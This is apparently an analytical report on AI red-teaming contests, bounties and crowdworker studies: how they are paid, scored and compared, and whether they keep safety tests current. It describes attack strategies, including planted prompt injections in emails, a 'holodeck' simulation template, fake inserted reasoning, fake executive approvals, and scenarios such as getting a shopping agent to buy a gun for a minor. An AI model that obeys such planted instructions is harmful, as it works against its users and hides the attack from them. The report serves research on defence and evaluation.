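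### A month of attacks on AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents, systems that can act through tools such as email or an online shop. The organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers.

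The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a definition of success. In one, contestants had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a customer identified to it as 14 years old. New scenarios opened each week. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw the results of each attempt immediately.

Contestants competed for a prize pool of $171,800. Some prizes went to those with the most successful attacks, while others rewarded speed or being the first to succeed. The organisers hoped this mixture would encourage different strategies and attract people with different levels of skill.

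The contest produced over 62,000 successful attacks, and every model failed in every scenario. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, so each averaged about 64 successes. Fewer than 2% of the successes were the first against a particular model in a particular scenario. The rest may include new methods, but contestants could also add to their totals by repeating old ones.

The paper gives some evidence of both. Most attacks were closely fitted to one scenario and one model, but a sizeable minority worked in many scenarios with few changes. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on a Google model when the attacker changed only the harmful request. Reusing such a template would make sense for someone competing on total successes.

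To study variety, the organisers used a computer to group successful attacks by similarity. The groups roughly matched different strategies, so the contestants did not all use the same method. The grouping does not show how many of the methods were new to developers, or whether the first-success prizes led to more unusual attacks than the prizes for total successes.

Contestants could invent a new way to make the shopping assistant buy the gun, but the scenarios gave them no reason to look for harms beyond the 44 that the organisers had chosen. The contest therefore covered the organisers' whole list but did not show how much that list had missed.

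Some of the 62,000 successes may not have been genuine. An automated judge made the initial decisions, and contestants could appeal to human experts, but they had no reason to appeal when the judge accepted an invalid attack. The organisers later applied a stricter automated judge before choosing 4,700 attacks for a test set.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has paid outsiders under two schemes to attack its constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject.

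Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first scheme, a bounty on HackerOne, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Only about 183 of them became active, though a single report could earn up to $15,000. Over two months, they tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Their pay rose with the number of questions the model answered.

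The bounty hunters spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, but none found a universal jailbreak. The count of successes depended heavily on how much detail Sharma and colleagues required in the model's answers. In nine reports, the model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When they required the same level of detail as the unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

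Many of the best reports also scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. The automatic grader counted how many expected details appeared in an answer, and it did not reliably distinguish background knowledge from usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the bounty hunters had mostly exploited the grader, which was easier to beat than the safeguard.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had deployed the system, which let participants keep receiving text for a short time after the classifier had flagged an answer. Finding that error was arguably more useful to Anthropic than another high score, but a count of universal jailbreaks would not include it.

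The second scheme was a challenge open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. They had to get the AI system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Since 339 is also the number of people who passed the first level, the count of participants probably leaves out those who tried and failed.

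Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants passed them all on the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

Anthropic offered no prize money at the start. On 5 February, the third day, it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to reward the other two finishers, which brought the total to $55,000.

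The challenge tested one system, first with unpaid entrants and then with prizes on offer. All four complete successes came after the offer, but this is weak evidence that the money helped. The paid period covered about five of the seven days, so if each success had been equally likely to come on any day, all four would have fallen in that period about 26% of the time. Entrants also had to work through the levels, so they would probably have finished late even without a prize.

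The bounty and the challenge are no easier to compare. The bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in about 4,700 hours, and the challenge produced one in about 3,700. If both groups had the same chance of success per hour, a single universal jailbreak would come from the challenge 44% of the time.

The tasks also differed. The bounty used a prototype that would have refused more than 40% of ordinary requests to Claude. For most of the programme, bounty hunters could resubmit a report only once, after learning which of their answers had passed. Entrants in the public challenge could use an automatic grader as they worked.

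Average earnings were modest despite the large prizes. Anthropic paid the bounty hunters about $92,000 for their reports, or roughly $20 per estimated hour of work. The $30,000 it promised during the public challenge came to about $8 an hour, and nearly all the entrants received nothing.

### Prizes for short attacks and for feedback

A contest can also reward attacks for qualities other than success, such as brevity. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 500 entrants tried to misdirect AI agents through prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. For each challenge, $200 went to the person with the shortest successful prompt, so a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one.

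Length also affected the overall ranking, because each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used (a token is a word or part of a word). The seven highest scorers shared a further $14,600. The organisers intended these rules to encourage innovation.

The rules give a tester who has already succeeded a reason to keep working, and a computer can measure length without expert judges. But a short attack is not necessarily new. In a similar contest at the bookshop, one tester might get the discount code by asking for a French translation in 20 words, and another could take her prize by making the same request in six. A third might expose a weakness that nobody had thought of, but she would lose to both if it took a long conversation.

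Some contests go further in discouraging long attacks. Feffer and colleagues mention one that gave no points to submissions over a set number of turns. Such limits simplify scoring and reward efficiency, but they exclude methods that depend on building up slowly.

OpenAI ran a more modest contest for feedback on ChatGPT in 2022. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes it as an early trial of a safety bounty. It attracted over 1,500 entries with little publicity and $20,000 of prizes, given as access to OpenAI's models. That is about $13 per entry. The number of discoveries may be lower than the number of entries, because some entries may have been invalid and others may have described problems that OpenAI's staff already knew about.

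### Crowdworkers, volunteers and staff

Anthropic's earlier work with crowdworkers is a useful comparison because those testers were paid regardless of what they found. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 307 of the 324 people Anthropic recruited came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and earned $20 an hour.

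Only a small minority of these crowdworkers were therefore paid by the hour. The rest were paid a piece rate, which gave them a reason to finish each conversation quickly. They could complete at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 to $19. That is close to the average for Anthropic's bounty hunters, although only the crowdworkers could count on the money.

Anthropic asked the crowdworkers to be creative and make up their own topics, but their pay did not depend on whether they did. They produced 38,961 attacks, which shows that a piece rate can yield a large collection. The study also found that some workers were particularly effective, so an average for the whole group can reflect who was recruited as much as how they were paid.

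Testers in *STAR* (2024) earned at least a living wage for their area. They spent 1,614 hours attacking language models, and people spent another 1,622 hours labeling the results, or about an hour of checking for each hour of attacks. Contests that rely on automated judges avoid much of that work but accept more of the errors that human checkers might catch.

Unpaid events can also attract many testers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 people volunteered to try to draw harmful content from large language models, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Gray Swan attracted about as many people two years later with a prize pool of $171,800. The volunteers had short sessions, while Gray Swan's contestants could keep returning for a month. Prizes may do more to keep people testing than to attract them, but the two events differed too much to show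 this.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that salaried staff usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment. A manager can therefore assign them a dull or unpleasant risk that would attract few contestants, though they may not examine it imaginatively.

There is some evidence that insiders find unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues' automated test of Anthropic's classifiers combined published methods with new ones that Anthropic's own red-teamers had found in earlier prototypes. About 4.4% of the attacks in that test got past the improved classifiers. Anthropic therefore already knew that some attacks would get through, and entrants in the later public challenge had hundreds of thousands of tries, so their success does not show that they had ideas the staff lacked.

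Staff may also get less credit than outsiders for inventiveness because less of their work becomes public. A 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found that only half of the exercises studied had published specific examples of harmful outputs. Developers usually disclosed costs only when they had used crowdworkers. Contests, however, are public from the start, and their organisers often publish the results.

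### The exercises side by side

The table summarizes these exercises. A dash marks missing information, not a zero. The tests from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models.

| Exercise | Testers | Pay | Target | Attempts or effort | Valid findings | Evidence of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdwork study, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | Anthropic's language models | 38,961 attacks | — | — |
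| OpenAI's feedback contest, 2022 | The public | $20,000 of access to its models | ChatGPT | Over 1,500 entries | — | — |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Over 2,000 volunteers | None | Large language models | — | — | — |
| STAR, 2024 | Paid US residents | At least a living wage | Language models | 1,614 hours | — | — |
| Anthropic's bounty, reported January 2025 | About 183 active bounty hunters | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 in total, including fees for surveys | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | About 4,700 hours, 113 reports | No universal jailbreak | Survey of strategies |
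| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 entrants | $55,000, shared by four finishers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | List of successful strategies |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 contestants | $171,800 pool | Agents built on 22 models | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes | Successful attacks grouped by similarity |
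| Shortest-prompt contest, 2025 | Over 500 contestants | $200 per challenge, plus $14,600 for top scorers | Ten models, with and without defences | — | Success in all 29 scenarios later compared with an automated attack | Prompt length only |

The last column contains the least useful evidence. A survey or a set of groups can show how varied the attacks in one exercise were. To measure novelty, organisers would also need a record of what the developer and other testers knew before the exercise began.

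### Why the totals cannot rank the groups

The entries for attempts count different things. One attempt in Gray Swan's contest was a single submission, while one report to Anthropic's bounty could contain answers to all ten questions and take weeks of work. A contestant with 50 successes may not have achieved more than a bounty hunter with one partly successful report.

Even within one contest, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per session. Gray Swan's contest had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by sessions, and one session can include many attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing the first with another contest's per-session rate would be misleading.

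The mix of tasks also affects success rates. Gray Swan's contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they used prompt injection and in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. If two equally skilled groups matched those rates, one that used prompt injection in 80% of its sessions would succeed about 23% of the time, and one that used it in 20% would succeed about 10% of the time. The first group would appear more than twice as good, although the groups differ only in what their testers chose or were told to do.

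Timing can also distort the results. OpenAI's o3 model joined Gray Swan's contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have raised the success rate against it. By then, contestants had spent weeks practising on other models and had found attacks that often worked on more than one. Employees who tested o3 on its first day would have started without that advantage.

Organisers also treat repeated attacks differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later Gray Swan contest with 13 models, removed only exact duplicates before calculating its results, so two prompts that differ by a comma still count as two attacks. Merging close variants could shrink one group's total much more than another's.

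A literature search found no study that gave the same system to contestants, hourly workers, staff and volunteers under the same conditions. The two experiments by Rehse, Valet and Walter come closest, but they varied only the bonus rule for outsiders.

*STAR* compares its testers' conversations with those from Anthropic's crowdworkers, a public contest on eight models, and ordinary users who had flagged a problem. The comparison shows what each group talked about, but the groups attacked different models, so any difference in the harm they found could come from the models rather than the people.

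Developers are better placed to make the comparison. Anthropic's own red-teamers, two outside firms, the UK AI Security Institute, bounty hunters and the public all tested the company's classifiers, but they tested various versions at different times. If Anthropic had given each group the same version, questions and number of hours, it could have learned much more about which group to use.

### How a contest can win through numbers

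The shortest-prompt contest shows how much a group's success rate can depend on the number of entrants. Nasr and colleagues compared its entrants with an automated attack in 29 scenarios, counting a scenario as broken if any entrant succeeded. By that measure, the entrants broke all 29, while the automated attack broke 69%.

Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the automated attack, and the other two did worse than it. People spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios, so even these individual results are rough. The crowd as a whole got a perfect score, but several hundred people could have tried a given scenario, and only one of them had to succeed.

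A popular chatbot will face thousands of attackers, and its developer needs to know whether any of them could break it. The crowd's total is the right figure for that purpose, but a perfect score does not show that prizes made anyone more creative.

A large crowd can also lower a contest's average success rate without making the best entrants any less skilled. Nasr and colleagues note that open contests attract many inexperienced people, and some entrants may submit attempts over and over, perhaps with a script.

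Suppose a contest receives 1,000 valid reports and an in-house team produces 100. Judges who do not know the source of each report sort them by method and find 35 methods in the contest's reports and 22 in the team's. The contest's lead may be due to its having ten times as many reports. Organisers could correct for this by comparing the team's 100 reports with a random sample of 100 from the contest.

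But suppose ten popular methods account for 90 contest reports each, while the other 25 account for only four each. A random sample of 100 contest reports would almost certainly include all ten popular methods. Each rare method would have about a 34% chance of appearing. On average, the sample would therefore contain about 19 methods, three fewer than the team found in the same number of reports.

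In this invented case, the contest still found 13 more methods than the team, and the developer may be glad to have them. But the team found more variety per report, and its work would have taken far less triage. An organiser could make the same calculation using people or hours instead of reports. For example, it could repeatedly draw five contestants at random and compare each group's combined findings with those of five employees.

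Such a comparison needs a full log of attempts and hours. If the organiser drew its groups only from prize winners, it would be comparing the best of a large crowd with an ordinary team.

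## Whether paid testers keep finding flaws and keep tests current

The exercises in the last section ran for a few months at most, so they show little about what happens to testing over several years. Keeping safety tests current depends on several things, and one can happen without the others. People have to keep searching and keep finding unfamiliar kinds of flaw, and someone has to turn their findings into tests and run them on the next version of the system.

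### Falling chances and rising rewards

The longest records of paid searches for flaws come from software bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne from December 2013 to February 2016. In most programmes, discoveries surged soon after launch and then declined over a long period. Typically, the number of discoveries in week t was proportional to 1/t^0.4. A programme with ten discoveries in its first week would have about four in its tenth week and two in the last week of its first year. Some programmes departed from this pattern. Discoveries at Twitter stayed almost constant, and those at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

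To explain why hunters leave, Maillart and colleagues built a model in which each further bug is harder to find but pays more. The chance of finding each bug is a fraction β of the chance of finding the one before, and its reward is Λ times the previous reward. As an invented example, suppose β is 0.8, Λ is 1.1 and the first bug pays $500. The sixth bug then pays about $805, but a hunter deciding whether to start has only a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of getting that far, so its expected value is about $264. To keep the expected value of each bug level, the company would have to raise the reward by 25% each time, because 1/0.8 is 1.25.

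The researchers then measured how often hunters reached a given number of bugs and how much they had earned by that point. The table shows what their estimates imply when a hunter's bug count doubles, for example from five to ten.

| Where the hunter searches | How often hunters get that far | Total earned by then | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme | Falls 72% | 2.6 times as much | Falls 27% |
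| All programmes together | Falls 52% | 2.4 times as much | Rises 14% |

Across the whole platform, higher rewards made up for the falling chance of finding another bug, but within a single programme they did not. Bug hunters therefore had good reason to find a few bugs at one company and then move on to the next.

These estimates assume that a hunter who stops can't find any more bugs. A hunter who finds five bugs at one company and then leaves for a new programme lowers the first company's figures, even if she could have found a sixth bug there. The rising rewards may instead reflect skill, since only the more skilled hunters reach a tenth bug and they may have found more valuable bugs from the start. The model also leaves out the time hunters spend searching, because Maillart and colleagues had no data on it.

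### More hunters and new programmes

Programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.14 times as many bugs (the number of bugs scaled as the number of hunters to the power 1.10). Maillart and colleagues took this as support for the theory that people find bugs others miss because each brings a different mix of skills and ways of thinking.

The result is surprising because hunters searching the same software should sometimes find the same bug, so the total should grow more slowly than the number of hunters. But the study compared different companies instead of adding hunters to one. A company with a lot of poorly defended software may attract many hunters and also have more bugs for each to find. Doubling the number of hunters at a small, well-defended company might add far fewer bugs to the total than the study's result suggests.

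New programmes also drew hunters away from existing ones. A new public programme opened about every two months, and in the simplest analysis, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. Older programmes lost less, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most. When the analysis controlled for lasting differences between companies, the estimated loss disappeared for programmes more than about 16 months old, perhaps because they had few reports left to lose. Sridhar's later work on HackerOne found conflicting evidence on whether new programmes take reports from old ones, so the size of this effect remains uncertain.

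Maillart and colleagues advised companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping the ones who had done well. They also suggested recreating the burst of activity at a launch by publicising major software updates and temporarily raising rewards. They describe an earlier proposal by Ozment to let the reward for a bug grow steadily until someone reports it. This would give hunters a reason to come back after the easy bugs had been found, though they might also delay reporting a bug while its reward grew.

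### How long individuals stay

There is little evidence about individual testers' careers. In the Chrome and Firefox programmes that Finifter and colleagues studied, the most common number of rewards per recipient was one. On HackerOne, a bug hunter was about a third as likely to pass 20 bugs in a programme as to pass ten, with similar drops at higher counts. Google's higher rewards in 2024 brought more top-tier reports from veterans, but those reports tapered off the following year.

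A few people stay much longer. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, spent nearly a year on Gray Swan's contest platform, the Arena. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. Gray Swan credits him with 924 successful attacks in its 2025 agent challenge and has since hired him as a red-team engineer.

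Contests can therefore be a route into salaried testing. Uber used its bounty programme to find people to hire, but Maillart and colleagues warned that hunters with no hope of a job might lose interest. The programme would then lose the variety that had justified opening it to a crowd.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000. They attacked agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios by planting instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material the agents would read. In one scenario, an agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and a marketing email tells it to mark a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack.

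Contestants could try as many attacks as they liked before submitting one for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The last thousand attempts produced about as many successes as an earlier thousand, without the decline that Maillart and colleagues found on HackerOne. This is good evidence that contestants kept searching for three weeks and that the models were still easy enough to break at the end.

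The Arena result is weak evidence that testers kept having new ideas, because the same trick could count again against another model, in another scenario, or against the same model with slightly different wording. The organisers removed only exact copies, and nobody repaired the models between attempts. A HackerOne programme, by contrast, pays for a bug once, and the company then fixes it, so the next reward has to come from a different bug.

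Suppose the bookshop runs a three-week contest of its own and records when each method first appears.

| Week | Attempts | Successes | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 31 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 29 | 0 |

A graph of successes against attempts would be almost straight, although the contestants had run out of new methods by the third week.

### Reused attacks in the Arena

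There is direct evidence that contestants reused attacks in the real contest. One template told the agent that it was inside a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and gave it a fake control panel. Near-identical versions worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The analysts found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes, and in four of the five cases a single contestant had submitted every version. Successful attacks on two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when contestants discovered such templates.

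The 50 most active contestants, about 11% of the total, also accounted for roughly 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. This small group could have kept the line straight by applying what they already knew to new targets.

However, the five templates account for only 117 attacks, so near-verbatim copying explains little of the total. It is harder to tell how often people used an old idea in new words. The analysts used AI models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, but the paper does not show when each one first appeared. They also left repeated use of one strategy by the same person in the data, because they saw no clearly correct way to remove it. The most successful strategy was to insert fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own. The next two, telling the agent to stop thinking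 critically and offering rewards or threats, were familiar forms of social engineering.

Another contest gave similar evidence. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, Lambda, a cloud-computing company, grouped 1,433 winning attacks from a competition it ran with the University of California, Berkeley. A fake approval from a vice-president that fooled an expenses agent was much the same trick as one that made a supply agent multiply an order by 50. This reuse helps developers see that one weakness affects many products, but counting each product as a separate discovery would exaggerate how inventive the attackers were.

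### Turning attacks into a benchmark

Gray Swan built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from the contestants' successful ones, taking up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. It then ran the attacks on the 13 original models and two others. Of these attacks, 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The selection method filled the benchmark with attacks on weak models, because more attacks had succeeded against them. Of the attacks selected, 344 were chosen from those that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the 44 were the most useful for testing strong models. They succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. As models improve, most of the benchmark will become too easy, and less than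 2% of it may still separate strong models from one another.

Gray Swan kept most of the attack texts private, which makes it harder for developers to train against the test. However, it gave each partner developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight models. Developers need those attacks to fix the flaws, but training on them makes later benchmark scores less informative.

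Outsiders also had to wait at least two and a half months after the contest ended for the comparison. The contest ran in the last quarter of 2025, and Gray Swan released the results in the week of 18 March 2026 (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Partner developers may have received their data sooner.

### How fixed tests age

Gray Swan's researchers argue that fixed security tests go out of date faster than tests of general ability because attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, who works for Gray Swan, says fixed tests create a false sense of security. Gray Swan sells an alternative, but organisations without that financial interest agree. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also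 argues for tests that keep evolving, and CAISI plans to use the contest data to improve its own tests.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection tested its Beam model and ten others with one fixed prompt injection, a message written as if it came from the user that asks the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The message came from AgentDojo, an academic benchmark released in 2024. On one of two sets of tasks, it worked against Beam 3.1% of the time. After Reflection added a short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material, that fell to 0.3%, and nine of the 11 models scored 0.5% or less. With most models this close to zero, the test can no longer show which of the good ones is best.

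Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated tester that adapts its attacks and makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios across a group of risks that included prompt injection.

The age of the AgentDojo message only partly explains this difference. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success, even if all used old methods. The scenarios also differed. Reflection says its in-house results measure resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt.

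### Later rounds and the 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan's researchers said they would try to repeat the contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. They have held it more often than that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

Success rates for the later rounds would help show whether models are improving faster than attackers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* includes a March 2026 post on the first round's results, but none on a later round's results through mid-August. Developers may publish scores for their own models, but these would not replace a full account of each round.

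Even complete figures would be hard to compare. The first round's overall rate of 3.2% is close to the 3.4% in the 2025 agent challenge, but the two contests used different models and scenarios, and only the later one required most attacks to stay hidden. Organisers could make rounds comparable by including one unchanged older model in all of them. Suppose contestants break that model in 3% of attempts in January and 6% in June, and break a new model in 3% of attempts in June. Organisers could then tell that contestants had become better at breaking the old model, and that the new one was half as vulnerable to the same people. Without the old model's June result, they would see only that the newest model in each round was broken in 3% of attempts, which would look like no progress.

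In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest whose $300,000 prize pool was seven and a half times the first round's. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored it and that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team leading models. In 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the best contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill. Gray Swan's online community had grown to about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said that "it definitely would be shrinking" without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. The new Arena therefore has beginners' challenges between major contests and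 offers training certificates, and top performers can get invitations to paid testing work.

His account fits the HackerOne pattern, in which interest fades unless someone renews it, but he also has a commercial reason to stress his company's role. Community size is a poor measure of how many people are searching. Only 464 people took part in the first prompt injection contest, which would be about 3% of Fredrikson's 15,000. In December, Gray Swan (2026) put the community at more than 23,000 red-teamers. This does not show that the relaunch attracted 8,000 people, because Fredrikson counted people on the Arena's Discord chat server and the later figure may count something else.

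### Prize money and the organiser's schedule

The first prompt injection contest awarded prizes only for attacks. Gray Swan and its partners wrote the scenarios, chose the models, set up the judging, and selected and re-ran the attacks for the benchmark. They also added GPT-5.1 partway through. Contestants could not add newer models themselves.

The HackerOne records also suggest that a standing offer of money is not enough to keep testers finding flaws. Discoveries declined even though the programmes kept paying and later bugs earned more on average. They rose again when new programmes launched, though usually at another company. The volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 took part without prizes, but they might not have returned for five contests in eight months.

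The 2025 agent challenge, the first prompt injection contest and the October 2026 contest cannot separate the effects of money and schedule. Each combined prizes with new scenarios and current models, and the October contest also had a redesigned platform and a much larger prize pool. If the October contest attracts more inventive attacks than the earlier ones, any of these changes could be the reason.

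Gray Swan could separate the effect of prizes from the effect of new scenarios by varying them independently. In its next round, it could offer prizes on a random half of the new scenarios and leave the other half unpaid. It could also keep some old scenarios open after the round ends, again with prizes on a random half. If testers abandon the old scenarios even with prizes, new material matters more than money. If they ignore the unpaid new scenarios, regular releases need prizes to attract testers. The organisers would need to count new attack methods as well as successful attacks.

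The organiser needs income too. Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses contestants' attacks to train Shade and a filter that it sells to companies. This gives it a commercial reason to collect new attacks and use them. In December 2026, it also launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip maker NVIDIA, which draws on techniques that the Arena community finds. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. An ordinary bounty has no such arrangement unless the developer assigns its own staff to turn reports into tests.

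### Salaried and unpaid maintenance

Developers can also keep tests current without paying for each discovery. The most basic method is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to see whether an old flaw has returned. Reflection did this while it trained Beam. People at three outside suppliers wrote 1,500 conversations for its test suite, 100 for each of 15 kinds of harm. Staff ran the suite at intermediate stages of safety training to see when the model became more or less safe. A public contest can't easily do that, because the public rarely has access to an unfinished model. But rerunning the same conversations doesn't produce new attacks.

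OpenAI has also tried to automate the search for new weaknesses. It trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, against defending models, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, while people succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, so it can apply new findings to the next model without waiting for a contest, a publication or a volunteer.

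These are OpenAI's own figures, and it is not clear how original GPT-Red's attacks are. One method credited to GPT-Red, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", has almost the same name as the most successful strategy among the Arena's contestants. The two may differ in detail, but OpenAI was one of the developers that received attacks from the Arena, so GPT-Red may not have found the method independently.

An in-house attacker can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red. It also reports that Sol has six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injections than OpenAI's best model had four months earlier. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections, on which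 attackers beat Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Direct and indirect injections are different problems, so both sets of results could be right. They suggest that developers should also test their models with attacks from outsiders, whether or not those outsiders work for a bounty.

Academic benchmarks are one outside source of tests, and the researchers who write them don't usually earn money for each flaw. The record on updating these benchmarks is mixed. Gray Swan's researchers compared eight earlier agent-security benchmarks, including one of their own, and marked all of them as lacking regular updates, though that comparison favours their new contest. AgentDojo had reached version 1.2.2 by the time Reflection used it, so its maintainers had at least revised the software. But Reflection ran the benchmark's default attack against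 every model.

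## What testers say motivates them

Records of bounties and contests show when people search and what they report, but not why they join or leave. To learn why, researchers have asked bounty hunters who look for software flaws, hobbyists who attacked chatbots soon after ChatGPT's release, and academics who build collections of attacks.

### Money, learning and reputation

The most detailed answers come from bounty hunters. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues ran two surveys and interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes each. In 2019 they asked 56 hunters, recruited through social media, mailing lists and Slack channels, to list everything that affected their choices. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, and 159 hunters then rated each factor on a seven-point scale. The researchers probably recruited most of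 these 159 by directly messaging 586 people with a recent public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

The ranking uses only which of two factors a person rated higher, because the step from "very important" to "extremely important" may not equal the step below it. The model gives each factor a weight. If two factors have weights a and b, the chance that a respondent prefers the first is a/(a + b). The last column of the table applies this formula to money and each of the other benefits.

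| Benefit of bounty hunting | Hunters who listed it unprompted (of 56) | Weight | Chance of preferring money to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 | — |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 | 58% |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible hours and location | 16 | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career opportunities | 11 | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 | 73% |
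| Helping others | 5 | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 4 | 0.013 | 94% |

Money was the top motive, narrowly ahead of learning. The two are hard to separate, because a technique learned this month may earn a bounty next month. Half of the interviewees described learning as an integral part of the work, whether it came naturally or they needed it to keep up. Eight interviewees said other motives mattered more to them than money. One of them looked for programmes that pay nothing, because flaws are easier to find there.

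Akgul and colleagues were surprised that reputation ranked low, since earlier research had suggested it might matter as much as money. Hunters may value what a reputation gets them more than the reputation itself. Several interviewees said a good record brings invitations to private programmes. In the ratings of what bounty platforms offer, those invitations had a weight of 0.107, compared with 0.043 for the platforms' reputation scores.

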